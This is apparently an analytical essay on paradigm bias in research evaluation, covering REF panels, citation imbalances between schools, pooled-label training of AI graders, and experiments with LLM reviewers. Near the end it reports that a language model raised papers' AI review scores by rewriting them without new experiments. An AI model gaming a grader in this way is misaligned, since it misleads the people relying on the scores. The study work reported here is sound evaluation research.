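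The defenders have good evidence that panels and journals agree, but this agreement doesn't show that their standards are neutral if the panel's members and the journals' editors come from the same school. As Mahoney observed, referees could agree perfectly because they share biases. The stronger correlation in economics may mean that its journals are better at finding good work, or that a single school runs both the journals and the panel.

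The critics' case is also partly circular. Stockhammer and colleagues define heterodox research as work that leading general journals would reject without review as outside their scope, "not on quality grounds". If that is why editors reject it, a low journal tier reflects a decision about scope and is a poor label for quality. But they assume that reason in their definition, and testing it would require examining the rejected papers, including those that editors turned down because they were weak.

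### Citations

Thousands of researchers decide separately what to cite, so citations seem to offer a check on the panels that doesn't depend on the panels' judgment. *The Objective Measurement of World-Leading Research* uses them as an objective check on the REF. It finds that Britain's share of a set of world-leading articles rose from 10 to 12 per cent between two assessment periods, which is consistent with the REF's conclusion that British research had improved. But citations can be a fair check between schools only if the schools cite each other evenly.

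Being small doesn't by itself lower a school's citations per paper, though people often assume it does. Stockhammer and colleagues, for instance, say that journal impact factors, which measure citations per article, favour dominant paradigms partly because their citation networks are bigger. But a small school has fewer papers to share its citations, as well as fewer researchers to cite them. Suppose school A publishes 800 papers a year and school B publishes 200, and every paper has 30 references, all to work by A or B. If each school cites only itself, A's 24,000 references go to 800 papers and B's 6,000 go to 200, so both schools average 30 citations per paper.

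| | References from each A paper to B | References from each B paper to A | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each school cites only itself | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Everyone ignores schools | 6 | 24 | 30 | 30 |
| Balanced exchange | 1 | 4 | 30 | 30 |
| Uneven exchange | 1 | 10 | 31.5 | 24 |

The averages are also equal if everyone cites A and B in proportion to their output, regardless of their own school. B falls behind only when its papers cite A more times, in total, than A's papers cite B. In the last row, B's 200 papers cite A 2,000 times, and A's 800 papers cite B 800 times. The difference of 1,200 adds 1.5 citations to the average A paper and takes 6 from the average B paper. B's small size doesn't cause the imbalance, but it makes the loss per paper larger.

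A school's size does affect how often its most successful papers are cited. A paper that half of its school's new papers cite will collect 400 citations a year in A and 100 in B, so a label that singles out the most cited work would favour A even if citing were perfectly balanced. Growth also affects average citation counts. If each school cites only its own papers from the year before, and A grows from 800 papers to 880 while B shrinks from 200 to 180, the older papers average 33 citations in A and 27 in B. A school that is losing members will therefore look worse on this measure even if its papers are just as good as before.

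Citation between schools of economics is very uneven. Dobusch and Kapeller (2012), in *A Guide to Paradigmatic Self-Marginalization*, argue that heterodox economists' own citing habits help to keep them marginal. According to their figures, as reported by Stockhammer and colleagues, 47.5 per cent of the citations in 13 leading heterodox journals went to 13 leading mainstream journals, while only 3 per cent of the mainstream journals' citations went to the heterodox ones. The number of citations in each direction could still be equal, but only if the mainstream journals made about 16 times as many citations in total, which is hard to believe of two groups of 13 journals.

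Heterodox economists can't easily make up the loss among themselves. In the sample, only about 13.5 per cent of the heterodox journals' citations went to other heterodox journals. An earlier study, *Heterodox journals networks and ranking* (2008), also found that authors in several heterodox journals cited the mainstream more than they cited other heterodox work.

A minority can instead rank its own journals. Developing Economics' *Ranking Heterodox Economics Journals* (2025) uses citations to measure influence within the heterodox community and gives more weight to citations from prestigious journals. This helps to compare heterodox journals with each other, but not with mainstream ones. Comparing A and B by the citations each receives from its own school would also be unfair. In the uneven example, A would average 29 such citations and B only 20, because a third of the references in B's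 papers are to A.

### Could the lower scores be deserved?

Uneven citation may be deserved. Heterodox economists may often cite mainstream work because they find its results useful, while mainstream economists may rarely find heterodox results useful. But a heterodox economist may also cite a mainstream paper to attack it, or because a referee expects the citation. A citation count weights all of these equally, so it can show where B's deficit comes from but not whether B deserves it.

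The two experiments can answer the quality objection because they changed a result or a name while keeping the methods or the statement the same. Mahoney showed that reviewers can mark down a method when its result contradicts their school's views, and Javdani and Chang showed that economists' agreement with a statement depends partly on the speaker's standing. But neither experiment shows how much bias contributes to qualitative articles' low scores or heterodox journals' low rankings.

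A better test for the REF would be to have qualitative specialists rescore a sample of qualitative articles, and quantitative specialists a sample of quantitative ones, without seeing the original scores. If the gap in scores between the two kinds of work disappeared, incompetent authors would be a poor explanation for it, unless the qualitative panel was more lenient. Nobody can run this test on the scores from the 2021 study, because Thelwall and colleagues had to delete them for confidentiality.

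Changes in a panel's membership offer another test. According to the Association for Heterodox Economics, earlier economics panels had identifiably heterodox members. If similar heterodox articles scored lower after those members left, the assessors' school of thought would be the likely cause. This comparison requires scores for individual articles, and it would mislead if universities stopped submitting heterodox work when the panel changed.

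Heterodox economists also cite the financial crisis of 2008 as evidence against the leading journals' judgment. Stockhammer and colleagues cite a study by Bezemer that discusses eleven authors who arguably foresaw the crisis, none of whom had published that research in a leading economics journal. If those journals were good judges of work on financial instability, one might expect at least some of this research to have appeared in them. But people often forecast crises, and a list of successes leaves out the heterodox forecasts that failed. A fair test would collect forecasts from both schools before anyone knew the outcome, and count the failures as well as the successes.

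## How training on pooled labels favours the majority's standards

A grader can learn a school's standards from the labels it is trained on. Developers usually merge the labels from every school into one dataset, without recording each labeller's school, and train the grader to reproduce as many labels as possible. When two schools rank the same papers differently, a grader that gives each paper a single score cannot match both rankings.

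### Fitting one score to two schools

The most common way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each paper a score, s, and the chance that a labeller prefers paper x to paper y depends only on the difference between their scores:

chance that x beats y = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(x) − s(y)))

This is the logistic function. Equal scores give x a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives it 73 per cent and a lead of 2 gives it 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With only two papers, the best fit gives x a probability equal to p, its share of the recorded choices, so the gap between the scores is ln(p / (1 − p)).

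Suppose 80 per cent of the labellers belong to school A and prefer x to y 90 per cent of the time. The other 20 per cent belong to school B and prefer x only 20 per cent of the time. In the pooled labels, x wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76 per cent of comparisons.

| Labels used for training | Share preferring x | Fitted score gap, s(x) − s(y) |
|---|---|---|
| A's only | 90% | 2.20 |
| B's only | 20% | −1.39 |
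| Pooled | 76% | 1.15 |

A single school whose members chose x 76 per cent of the time would produce the same gap of 1.15, so nobody could tell from the pooled result that there are two schools. Members of that single school would be a little unsure about the choice, whereas A and B are each fairly sure of opposite answers.

A grader with these scores picks x. It agrees with A's labellers 90 per cent of the time and with B's 20 per cent, so its pairwise accuracy is 76 per cent. A grader given each labeller's school could pick x for A and y for B, which would raise accuracy to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 88 per cent. The whole difference comes from B, whose labellers agree with the first grader 20 per cent of the time and with the second 80 per cent. More labels would not remove this difference, because no grader can exceed 76 per cent on this pair without information about the labeller's school.

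A large minority can outweigh the majority if its members agree with one another more. In this example, A's members agree more than B's do, so x comes out ahead whenever A supplies more than about 43 per cent of the labels.

### From scores to decisions

A score gap of 1.15 still reflects the preference of about a quarter of the labellers for y. But a funder who always takes the higher-scoring of two proposals will take x every time, rather than 76 per cent of the time.

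The same thing happens when developers use the scores to train a second model that proposes research. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. If the model starts out equally likely to propose x or y, its odds of proposing x at the best trade-off between score and penalty are (0.76 / 0.24) to the power 1/w, where w is the weight of the penalty. If w is 1, the model proposes x 76 per cent of the time, which happens to match the labellers. If w is 0.5, it proposes x 91 per cent of the time. If w is 0.1, it proposes y about once in 100,000 attempts.

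Some training methods remove the dissent even earlier. Suppose a grader must name a winner and gets a reward of 1 when it matches the label and 0 otherwise. If it names x with probability q, its expected reward is 0.76q + 0.24(1 − q), or 0.24 + 0.52q, which is highest when q is 1. Training therefore pushes the grader towards naming x every time. Scientific Judge, the citation-based grader, learned from rewards of this kind. Each of its pairs has only one label, but the same arithmetic applies across many similar pairs. If A's kind of paper has more citations in 76 per cent of them, the grader's expected reward is highest when it always chooses A's kind.

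### The Borda count

When there are many papers to rank, the outcome also depends on which other papers are in the dataset. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study training with hidden context, which is anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input, such as the labeller's identity. They proved that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data ranks items by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. An item's Borda count is the average chance that it beats another item when a randomly chosen labeller compares them. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the items, and a model flexible enough to give each item any score. Rajkumar and Agarwal had explored similar results in 2014, but without hidden context.

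Under a Borda count, the majority's favourite can lose. Suppose labellers compare every pair among six papers. Everyone in A, again 80 per cent of the labellers, ranks x first, then y, then the other four. Everyone in B ranks y first, then the other four, then x. Paper x wins 80 per cent of its comparisons. Paper y wins only 20 per cent of its comparisons with x but all of those with the other four papers, an average of 84 per cent. Paper y therefore gets the higher fitted score, even though four-fifths of the labellers prefer x. Paper x would have scored higher if the dataset had contained only x and y.

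B's favourite wins here because A also thinks well of it. A paper that B ranked first and A ranked last would win only 20 per cent of its comparisons. So pooled training can favour minority work that the majority respects, and it most disadvantages work that only the minority values. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that labellers may have an incentive to misreport their preferences. In the example, A's members could return x to first place by falsely ranking y last of the six papers.

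Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises college applicants, most of them from richer families. These applicants prefer answers about things other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training on everyone's feedback teaches the chatbot to mention it less. The richer students gain slightly, while the poorer ones lose information they need to pay for college.

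A grader trained on numerical scores is usually fitted by least squares, which learns the average score, so how strongly experts feel about a paper affects the result. Suppose A's experts, who make up 80% of the pool, give two papers 6 and 5, while B's experts give them 3 and 9. The averages are 5.4 and 5.8, so the second paper ranks higher, although it would lose 80 to 20 if the experts compared the two directly. Training on scores can therefore protect a minority that cares a great deal about a paper, but it also gives more influence to any school that exaggerates its scores.

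These examples assume that both schools label the same papers. In peer review they often don't, because editors try to find reviewers who know a paper's methods. In the earlier example, A's experts score paper P3 at 4 and B's score it at 9. Its average would be 5.0 if its reviewers were drawn at random from the whole field, but 9 if they all came from B. A grader can often recognise B's work from the text, so it could learn to apply B's standards to B's papers even from pooled labels. Pooling therefore does the least harm when each school labels its own papers, and the most when the majority labels all of them.

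Developers can sometimes detect the problem without knowing who the labellers were. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to estimate a range of possible scores for each item instead of a single score. They tested this on a dataset in which some labellers had judged a chatbot's answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The models' estimates showed that the labels reflected conflicting aims, although their input did not identify the aim behind each label. The same method might flag a research paper as contested, but it would not show which school objected to it or why.

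### A grader trained on citations

Scientific Judge is one of the largest graders of this kind. Tong and colleagues drew its 720,341 training pairs from 2.1 million preprints posted by the end of 2024. Physics supplied 83 per cent of the pairs, while economics, statistics, quantitative biology and several other fields together supplied 2 per cent. A pair qualified only if the more cited paper led by at least eight citations and by at least 30 per cent of its own citation count.

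Scientific Judge was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to each question and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. In the tests, the model sees each pair of papers in both orders and must pick the right paper both times, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. After training, the most accurate version was right on 89.7 per cent of pairs in mathematics, 83.5 per cent in computer science, 81.2 per cent in physics and 77.4 per cent in the remaining fields. GPT-5.4, with only a prompt, did better in computer science, at 87.5 per cent, and slightly better in the remaining fields.

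Training also improved the grader on papers and labels unlike those it had learned from.

| Test of the most accurate version | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| ICLR review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

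Tong and colleagues also trained a version only on pairs from computer science, and its accuracy still rose in other fields, from 79.9 to 83.3 per cent in mathematics, 64.4 to 70.9 in physics and 63.9 to 71.2 in the remaining fields. They conclude that the grader captures patterns of scientific value shared across fields and measures.

#### General quality or a mainstream preference?

Scientific Judge may have achieved these results by learning to recognise good research, since a well-chosen problem and a useful method should impress reviewers and attract citations in most fields. It may also have learned the majority's preferences. The same research communities write the reviews and supply the citations, so a grader that learned their preferences from one would do well on the other. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and high accuracy on a new measure does little to distinguish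 between them.

Suppose schools A and B prefer the same paper in 85 per cent of pairs, and a grader always picks the one A prefers. If 80 per cent of the labels come from A and the rest from B, the grader's accuracy is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 85 = 97 per cent, even though it has learned nothing about the standards peculiar to B. It will also score 97 per cent on any new test whose labels come from the two schools in the same proportions.

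The ICLR test was especially unlikely to expose a disagreement between schools. To obtain reliable labels, Tong and colleagues removed the half of each year's papers whose review scores varied most, then kept only the highest-rated and lowest-rated tenths of the rest. The two papers in a pair differed by a median of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. These steps make sense for testing whether the grader can recognise papers that reviewers clearly liked, but they discard many of the papers on which reviewers from different schools would disagree.

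The result for online attention gives some support to the mainstream explanation. The attention labels came from Altmetric, which tracks mentions in news reports, social media and other sources, and which Tong and colleagues note measures attention, not scientific quality. Scientific Judge predicted these labels almost as well as it predicted review scores, so at least part of what it learned may be what makes a paper popular. But good papers also attract attention, and the attention test reused papers from the pool built for the citation test.

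#### Why the controls do not match schools

Tong and colleagues checked whether the grader relied on well-known authors or institutions. They built 541 pairs in which both papers had the same computer scientist as an author and appeared in the same quarter and subfield. They also matched 245 pairs by topic, using a model that measures the similarity of titles and abstracts. Training still improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points across both checks and both model sizes, so the grader is unlikely to have merely learned to favour famous people or fashionable subjects.

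Two papers matched by topic can still come from different schools. A theorem about when an agent would deceive its overseers could easily be paired with an experiment that measures deception in current models, and the label would then record which one attracted more citations. If theorists often cite experiments but experimenters rarely cite theorems, that label will tend to favour the experiment. Closer matching might exclude such pairs, since each school has its own vocabulary, but a test without them could not show how the grader compares the schools.

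The author check comes closer to holding the school fixed, because most researchers stay in one school for years. The improvement there suggests that training taught the grader more than a preference for one school over another, but the grader could still have paradigm bias. It could rank a theorist's papers correctly against each other and still rank all of them too low relative to experimental work. It could also rank them by how much they resemble experimental work, if the theorist's most experimental papers are the ones other people cite.

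One comparison from the 2025 test shows how this might look in practice. Scientific Judge compared a report on training a language model called Kimi k1.5 with a paper containing computer-checked proofs. Its reasoning called formal methods "a niche but important area" and the second paper rigorous, but it chose Kimi because of its benchmark results and the wide interest in language models. The choice was correct because the question was only which paper had more citations, but the same reasoning would be a poor way to decide which paper was better. The grader does sometimes favour theory. In an ICLR example, it chose a paper on the logical power of neural networks over one that built a list of emotive words in Amharic, and the reviewers had strongly agreed.

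#### Training another model on the grader's choices

Tong and colleagues used a small version of Scientific Judge to train Scientific Thinker, the model that proposes follow-up research. For each pair of proposed ideas, the grader had to pick the one that would collect more citations, and its choice counted as a full win however narrow the preference. The 4,000 papers used as starting points in training were also all highly cited.

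On 200 further papers from the same period, the larger Scientific Thinker's ideas beat those of the same model before training 81.5 per cent of the time, as judged by majority vote of three leading language models. Tong and colleagues describe the winning ideas as having higher potential impact, but the question they put to the three models was again which idea would collect more citations, and nobody carried out the proposed research. The result shows that Scientific Thinker learned to propose ideas that language models predict will be cited more. Tong and colleagues did not measure whether its ideas became more alike or moved towards one school.

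In a second run, a model not trained on citations replaced Scientific Judge, and the resulting ideas still won 73.0 per cent of the time. Training the grader on citations therefore explains only part of the improvement. The replacement model could already predict fairly well which ideas attract citations, probably because of the text it had learned from, so avoiding research labels altogether would not guarantee a neutral grader.

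### Graders trained on journal tiers

Gong and colleagues trained their journal-tier graders by fine-tuning, which adjusts a model directly towards the right answer for each example. The four possible answers were exceptional, strong, fair and limited, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Each field had its own set of models, and the test articles all appeared after June 2025.

| Field | Best trained model | Best model without this training |
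|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 85.5% | 33.5% |
| Economics | 69.5% | 44.5% |
| Communication | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| Sociology | 65.5% | 31.9% |
| Management | 59.2% | 38.8% |
| Political science | 58.5% | 35.0% |
| Business and finance | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| Public administration | 55.0% | 30.0% |

The amount of training data does not explain the differences between fields, since psychology had fewer than half as many examples as economics. Gong and colleagues suggest that psychology's publishing conventions are more standardised, but they have no independent measure of this.

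#### The comparison with experts

In management, 48 journal editors and editorial board members rated eight pitches each and, on average, identified the right tier 36.2 per cent of the time. On the 89 pitches where their vote produced a clear winner, the majority was right 41.6 per cent of the time, while two trained models working together were right 62.9 per cent of the time. The experts' agreement on the exact tier was only 0.047 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, though they agreed rather more about which ideas were better than others.

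The comparison shows that the trained models are much better than editors at predicting where an idea was published. It does not show that they judge research better, because the experts gave their opinion of an idea's quality and the study marked them against the journal in which the idea had appeared. An editor who recognised an excellent idea in a minor journal would have been marked wrong. Gong and colleagues say that a journal's tier is a proxy for how a field evaluates work and not a measure of its true quality.

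#### What the models learned

Gong and colleagues give a weak argument that the models did not rely on superficial clues. They note that models without the training stayed close to chance, but an untrained model may detect the clues without linking them to particular tiers, and thousands of labelled examples would teach it those links.

A model could do well by recognising the subject of a pitch and recalling the tier that usually goes with it. In the psychology list, for example, the *Journal of Environmental Psychology* is one of only four journals in the strong tier, while *Psychology of Religion and Spirituality* is in the limited tier. The pitches were also supposed to leave out methods, but of the two examples in the supplement, one mentions an experiment and the other a three-wave survey. If journals in different tiers publish different kinds of evidence, the models could have learned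 that too.

Shortening the pitches to two or three sentences affected two of the management models very differently. The larger model's score fell only from 55.0 to 49.2 per cent, so it had learned something that did not depend on most of the wording. The smaller model's score fell from 57.5 to 33.3 per cent, which suggests that it relied heavily on details that the short version left out.

The management models' judgement was also fairly specific to their field. When Gong and colleagues tested them on the other seven fields, average accuracy was between 32.4 and 37.9 per cent, compared with 65.3 per cent for the best models trained on each field. A general ability to recognise good research should have transferred better. The computer-science version of Scientific Judge did transfer, but choosing between two papers is easier than assigning one of four tiers, and even a small preference shared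 across fields can help with it.

The clearest sign that models learn the standards in their labels comes from training them on labels from different periods. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 classified 46.7 per cent of recent articles correctly, against 58.3 per cent for the same model trained on recent articles. The model trained on older articles put about 50 per cent too many in the exceptional tier. Gong and colleagues attribute this to rising competition for space in the top journals, which would mean that the model was applying the standards of the earlier period. It was also trained on about a quarter fewer examples, which may explain some of its lower accuracy. If training can pass on the standards of a period, it can presumably also pass on those of a school of thought.

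A model can learn these standards from labels without anyone writing them down. Eleven leading models that received explicit criteria for novelty and usefulness averaged only 31.1 per cent in management. Models trained to reason before answering reached 40.3 per cent, well below those trained directly on the labels. Gong and colleagues think that the standards are largely tacit, much as Kuhn thought that students absorb a paradigm from its standard examples. If they are right, developers cannot rely on a grader's stated reasons to find paradigm bias and have to compare its scores across schools of thought.

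#### The warning about dominant paradigms

Gong and colleagues warn that models trained on these records may inherit known biases in favour of incremental work and "toward dominant paradigms". Their journal lists show how this could happen. *Qualitative Research in Psychology* and *Critical Sociology* are both in the limited tier, so the models were trained on every article from either journal as an example of the lowest-rated work. The economics list does not include the *Cambridge Journal of Economics*, a leading heterodox journal. A grader trained on that list would have to judge much heterodox work by what it had learned from other economics.

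The lists do not prove that the models are biased. Qualitative and critical work also appears in higher-ranked journals, and *Qualitative Sociology* is in the fair tier. The articles in the limited tier may be weaker on average. But a model trained to predict the tier is rewarded for a correct prediction regardless of why the journal is in that tier.

Confidence scores would not solve the problem. The trained models were usually more confident when they were right, meaning that they matched the journal's tier. Across the eight fields, they were right on 94.6 per cent of the articles in their most confident tenth. Gong and colleagues propose using the models for triage, so that the clearest cases are quickly accepted or rejected and people examine the rest. But if a minority school's articles nearly always appear in low-tier journals, the model can learn to place them there with great confidence.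 Triage would then send fewer of these articles to people who might correct the mistake. Gong and colleagues accept that good calibration does not remove the bias in the original selection.

### Missing results by school

Neither paper reports accuracy by school in its main text or appendices. Tong and colleagues break their results down by field and type of test, and Gong and colleagues by field and tier. Together, the two studies show that graders can learn what communities and journals reward. The two-school calculation shows how that could disadvantage a minority, but neither study measures whether it did.

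An evaluator could start with the test pitches and model predictions that Gong and colleagues have released. Specialists could sort the 200 sociology pitches by school, and a panel from the same school could rate each one. If the model's errors were lower on average for one school than for the other, that would be direct evidence of paradigm bias by the panel's standard. But only 50 of the sociology pitches come from the limited tier, which contains ten journals, so a convincing test would need many more articles from minority schools.

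For Scientific Judge, an evaluator could record the school of each paper and report accuracy separately for pairs from school A, pairs from school B and mixed pairs. In the mixed pairs, the direction of the errors matters more than their number. If the grader wrongly picked A's paper much more often than it wrongly picked B's, it would be favouring A even more than the citation-based labels do. Equal numbers of errors in each direction would show only that the grader was no more biased than its labels, so the evaluator would still need judges from both schools to check whether the labels were fair.

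## Evidence from language models used as reviewers

The most direct experiments on rival schools of thought have used prompted graders, because a prompt is much easier to change than a set of training labels. An experimenter can give a model the same article several times, change only the paradigm it is prompted to adopt, and measure how much the score changes.

### Partisan prompts in sociology

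Thelwall and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind on ChatGPT. In the October 2025 experiment, they asked ChatGPT 5 for pairs of current sociological paradigms whose followers would consider each other's work worthless, and it listed eight. One pair was positivism, which looks for regularities in society that surveys and experiments can measure, and postmodernism, which holds that language shapes all knowledge and that nobody has a neutral standpoint. ChatGPT also wrote the database searches for articles in each paradigm. Researchers would normally make these choices themselves, but Thelwall and colleagues wanted paradigms that the model clearly had information about, so that missing information could not explain a lack of effect. The searches produced 1,490 articles, up to 100 from each paradigm.

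A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, then scored each article from 1* to 4* on its title and abstract. Every prompt included the guidance on originality, significance and rigour that Britain's REF gives its human assessors. The prompts differed only in the sentence about the model's allegiance. The model tends to give articles 3*, so Thelwall and colleagues ran each prompt five times per article and averaged the scores.

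| Prompt | Instruction about paradigms | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Follower | Follow the article's paradigm | Highest |
| Neutral | None | Slightly below the follower's |
| Antagonistic follower | Follow the article's paradigm and oppose its rival | Lower than expected |
| Opponent | Follow the rival paradigm | Low |
| Antagonistic opponent | Follow the rival paradigm and oppose the article's | Lowest |

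The antagonistic opponent gave the lowest average score in 14 of the 16 paradigms. Followers scored their own paradigm only slightly higher than the neutral prompt did, so most of the partisanship was in marking the other side down. In most pairs, the neutral prompt gave the two paradigms similar scores, but each paradigm clearly led when its own follower scored both.

The antagonistic follower's low scores are puzzling, because nothing in its instructions told it to oppose the article's paradigm. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that telling the model to oppose something may make it harsher in general. If so, comparing the antagonistic opponent with the neutral prompt exaggerates the effect of the paradigm, and comparing it with the antagonistic follower is fairer.

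They also suggest that the searches put some articles under the wrong paradigm. In their check, 66 per cent of the articles were classified correctly and 23.5 per cent belonged to the opposing paradigm. If a prompt has an equal and opposite effect on articles from the opposing paradigm, and no effect on those that fit neither, the measured effect would be a little over 40 per cent of the true one.

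For the December experiment, Thelwall and colleagues picked five pairs of paradigms themselves, checked them against the literature and refined the searches by hand. They collected 3,940 articles, with 86.5 per cent filed correctly and 5.5 per cent from the opposing paradigm. Under the same assumptions, the measured effect would be about 81 per cent of the true effect.

The new prompts described a set of beliefs without naming the paradigm. For instance, one described the model as believing in discoverable social regularities and objective measurement, and the partisan version also described it as valuing the rival beliefs less. In seven of the ten paradigms, the partisan prompt for the rival side produced the lowest average score. In six of those seven, the neutral and follower averages both lay outside that score's 95 per cent confidence interval.

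The largest gap was in the scores of interpretivist articles, which study how people make sense of their everyday lives. The model scored them substantially lower under positivist instructions than under neutral or interpretivist ones. The pattern was different for critical data studies, which examines the values hidden in data and algorithms, and computational sociology, which models society with simulations and networks. When prompted with the beliefs of critical data studies, the model scored computational articles fairly leniently unless the prompt also told it to value computational beliefs less. Marxist and materialist feminist articles did not score lower when the model adopted the more cultural paradigm paired with theirs. Thelwall and colleagues suspect that the model has learned how sociologists in these paradigms regard one another.

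Few developers would tell a grader to devalue interpretivism, but many might describe good research in terms that positivists take for granted. The December results suggest that such a description could be enough to lower the scores of interpretivist research. Thelwall and colleagues point out that even "rigour" could mean reproducibility and the removal of subjectivity, or include researchers' reflection on their own part in the study.

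The model also wrote a short report with each score. In some reports it praised an article for fitting a named paradigm, but Thelwall and colleagues found none in which it justified a low score by saying the article did not fit. In a report on one low-scoring article, it asked for "deeper theoretical engagement", a reasonable request for many papers. The bias therefore showed in the average scores but not in the reports, which are what people would check in an inspection like AAAI's.

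Thelwall and colleagues stress that their findings do not show an existing bias in ChatGPT, only that some prompts can induce one. The similar scores under the neutral prompt are only mild evidence against a default bias, because no experts scored the articles and a model that gives nearly everything 3* will tend to score two schools alike whatever their merits. Both experiments used one small, now outdated model in one field, with guidance that the REF wrote to be inclusive.

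### When two models disagree

Comparing two models can be informative even without expert scores. Thelwall had two models with downloadable weights, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, each score 73,489 articles by the REF's criteria. The articles came from 15 life and health sciences journals published by MDPI. Thelwall then tested which words were unusually common in the titles and abstracts of the higher-scoring half and which in those of the lower-scoring half.

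The word "virus" appeared in 8.7 per cent of the articles that GPT-OSS-120B scored higher and 3.2 per cent of those it scored lower, while "questionnaire" appeared in 1.8 and 5.3 per cent respectively. Some of this could reflect the journals, since a selective journal about viruses would produce the same pattern, but many such differences also appeared within single journals. Gemma's scores showed broadly similar patterns. As in the REF, the word "we" was associated with high scores from both models.

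The models disagreed on some subjects. GPT-OSS-120B gave relatively high scores to research on viruses and genomes, while Gemma gave relatively high scores to research on machine learning and randomised trials. Suppose that GPT-OSS-120B scores virus articles 0.4 points above machine-learning articles on average, and Gemma scores them 0.1 points above. Both models scored the same articles, so under any reference standard the correct gap is the same for both, and at least one model must be biased. We cannot tell which one from this comparison alone.

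Part of the disagreement may come from how widely each model spreads its scores. Working from titles and abstracts, GPT-OSS-120B gave the journals averages that span 0.48 points, while Gemma's span 0.38, so GPT-OSS-120B would give relatively high scores to any subject that both models rate highly. But spread cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-OSS-120B also gave relatively high scores to articles that mention "prevalence". Gemma tended to score these articles low, and a wider spread alone would have made GPT-OSS-120B's scores for them even lower.

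The same reasoning applies when a single model reads different versions of an article. Both models tended to rate articles about patients relatively lower when given the full text instead of only the title and abstract, so each model must be biased with at least one kind of input.

Comparing models cannot reveal a bias they share. Both models gave relatively low scores to articles based on questionnaires, but the comparison cannot show whether those scores were right. Thelwall cites evidence that larger models differ less from one another than smaller ones do, which would make the comparison less sensitive even if the larger models were just as biased.

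Viruses are a subject and questionnaires are a method, so neither is a school of thought, though health researchers who use surveys and those who work in laboratories do have different ideas of good evidence. The words "qualitative", "interviews" and "themes" were each associated with higher scores from GPT-OSS-120B within one journal and with lower scores in none, contrary to the expectation that models undervalue qualitative research. In several health fields, the REF's human assessors tended to give low scores to articles with the same words. The two sets of articles are different, so this doesn't show that the model was fairer, but a prompted grader evidently doesn't reproduce every preference of human panels.

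### How alike AI reviews are

A shared bias matters more if AI reviewers also share most of their other opinions. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) measured how similar AI reviews are. They took all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026, including the 21 per cent of reviews that a detector had classified as fully AI-generated. They converted each review into a list of numbers that represents its content and wording, then calculated how close these lists were, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

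Fully AI-generated reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for the other reviews. The difference was small but appeared in all 21 of the conference's subject areas. The difference was larger when Baumann and colleagues generated new AI reviews for 60 of the papers.

| Average similarity | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of the same paper | 0.811 | 0.882 |
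| Reviews of different papers | 0.470 | 0.553 (Claude), 0.646 (GPT-5.1) |

Some of this similarity is stock phrasing. Claude used "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7 per cent of the papers, while the most common phrases in the human reviews appeared in reviews of fewer than 1 per cent. But when Baumann and colleagues compared only the weaknesses and questions in reviews of the same paper, the gap was wider, so the reviews were also alike in their criticisms.

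AI reviewers' scores also correlated more strongly with one another (0.49) than with human scores (0.15). Among the 8,015 papers with both kinds of review, human scores better predicted the final decision. A randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average human score than a randomly chosen rejected one about 82 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for AI scores. This comparison probably overstates the human reviewers' advantage, because most of these papers would have had more human reviews than AI ones to average, and the committee may have discounted reviews that looked automated.

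Baumann and colleagues argue that correlated errors are worse than scattered ones, because scattered errors partly cancel out when a committee combines its reviews. Suppose each reviewer's error has a standard deviation of 1 point. If the errors are independent, the average of four reviews has an error of 0.5 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of four has an error of 0.79 points, and adding more reviews cannot bring it below 0.71. However, the observed correlation of 0.49 is between scores rather than errors, so some of it may reflect quality that all the models recognised.

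This argument favours human reviewers only if they err in different directions. Mahoney's behaviourists shared a bias, and adding more behaviourist reviewers would not have removed it. A committee drawn from several schools should do better than one model consulted many times, but a committee from one school might not. Similar wording in AI reviews also doesn't show which school's standards the AI reviewers share. Baumann and colleagues make the related point that the useful question is what AI is biased towards.

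They also found that a language model could raise a paper's AI score by rewriting it without new experiments. The model had seen the paper's AI review, and the rewrite cost about 25 cents. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. The rewritten papers also resembled one another more than the originals did. Because rewriting can raise scores this much, a test that recasts papers in a rival school's idiom also needs to include some papers paraphrased in their own school's idiom.

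### Critical and unconventional papers

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, looked for human work that AI reviewers undervalue. They took 100 human-written ICLR submissions and had a system of DeepSeek models write 100 more papers on the same topics. It invented plausible results instead of running the experiments. A DeepSeek model then reviewed all 200 papers, and those that averaged below 6 out of 10 went through up to five rounds of revision based on its reviews.

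The AI reviewer initially accepted 78 per cent of the AI papers and 49 per cent of the human ones. Li and colleagues asked people to choose the better paper in the 15 pairs where the AI paper had the largest lead. The participants chose the human paper 56.7 per cent of the time and the AI paper 33.3 per cent. The AI reviewer had accepted every AI paper after two rounds of revision, but it still rejected about 5 per cent of the human papers after all five rounds.

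Li and colleagues noticed that low-scoring human-written papers often dealt with bias, risk, attacks on AI systems or the limits of a method. Human-written papers with more negative words in the abstract also tended to score lower. Researchers who study such problems could be considered a school, so these findings may be the closest thing to a test of paradigm bias in machine learning.

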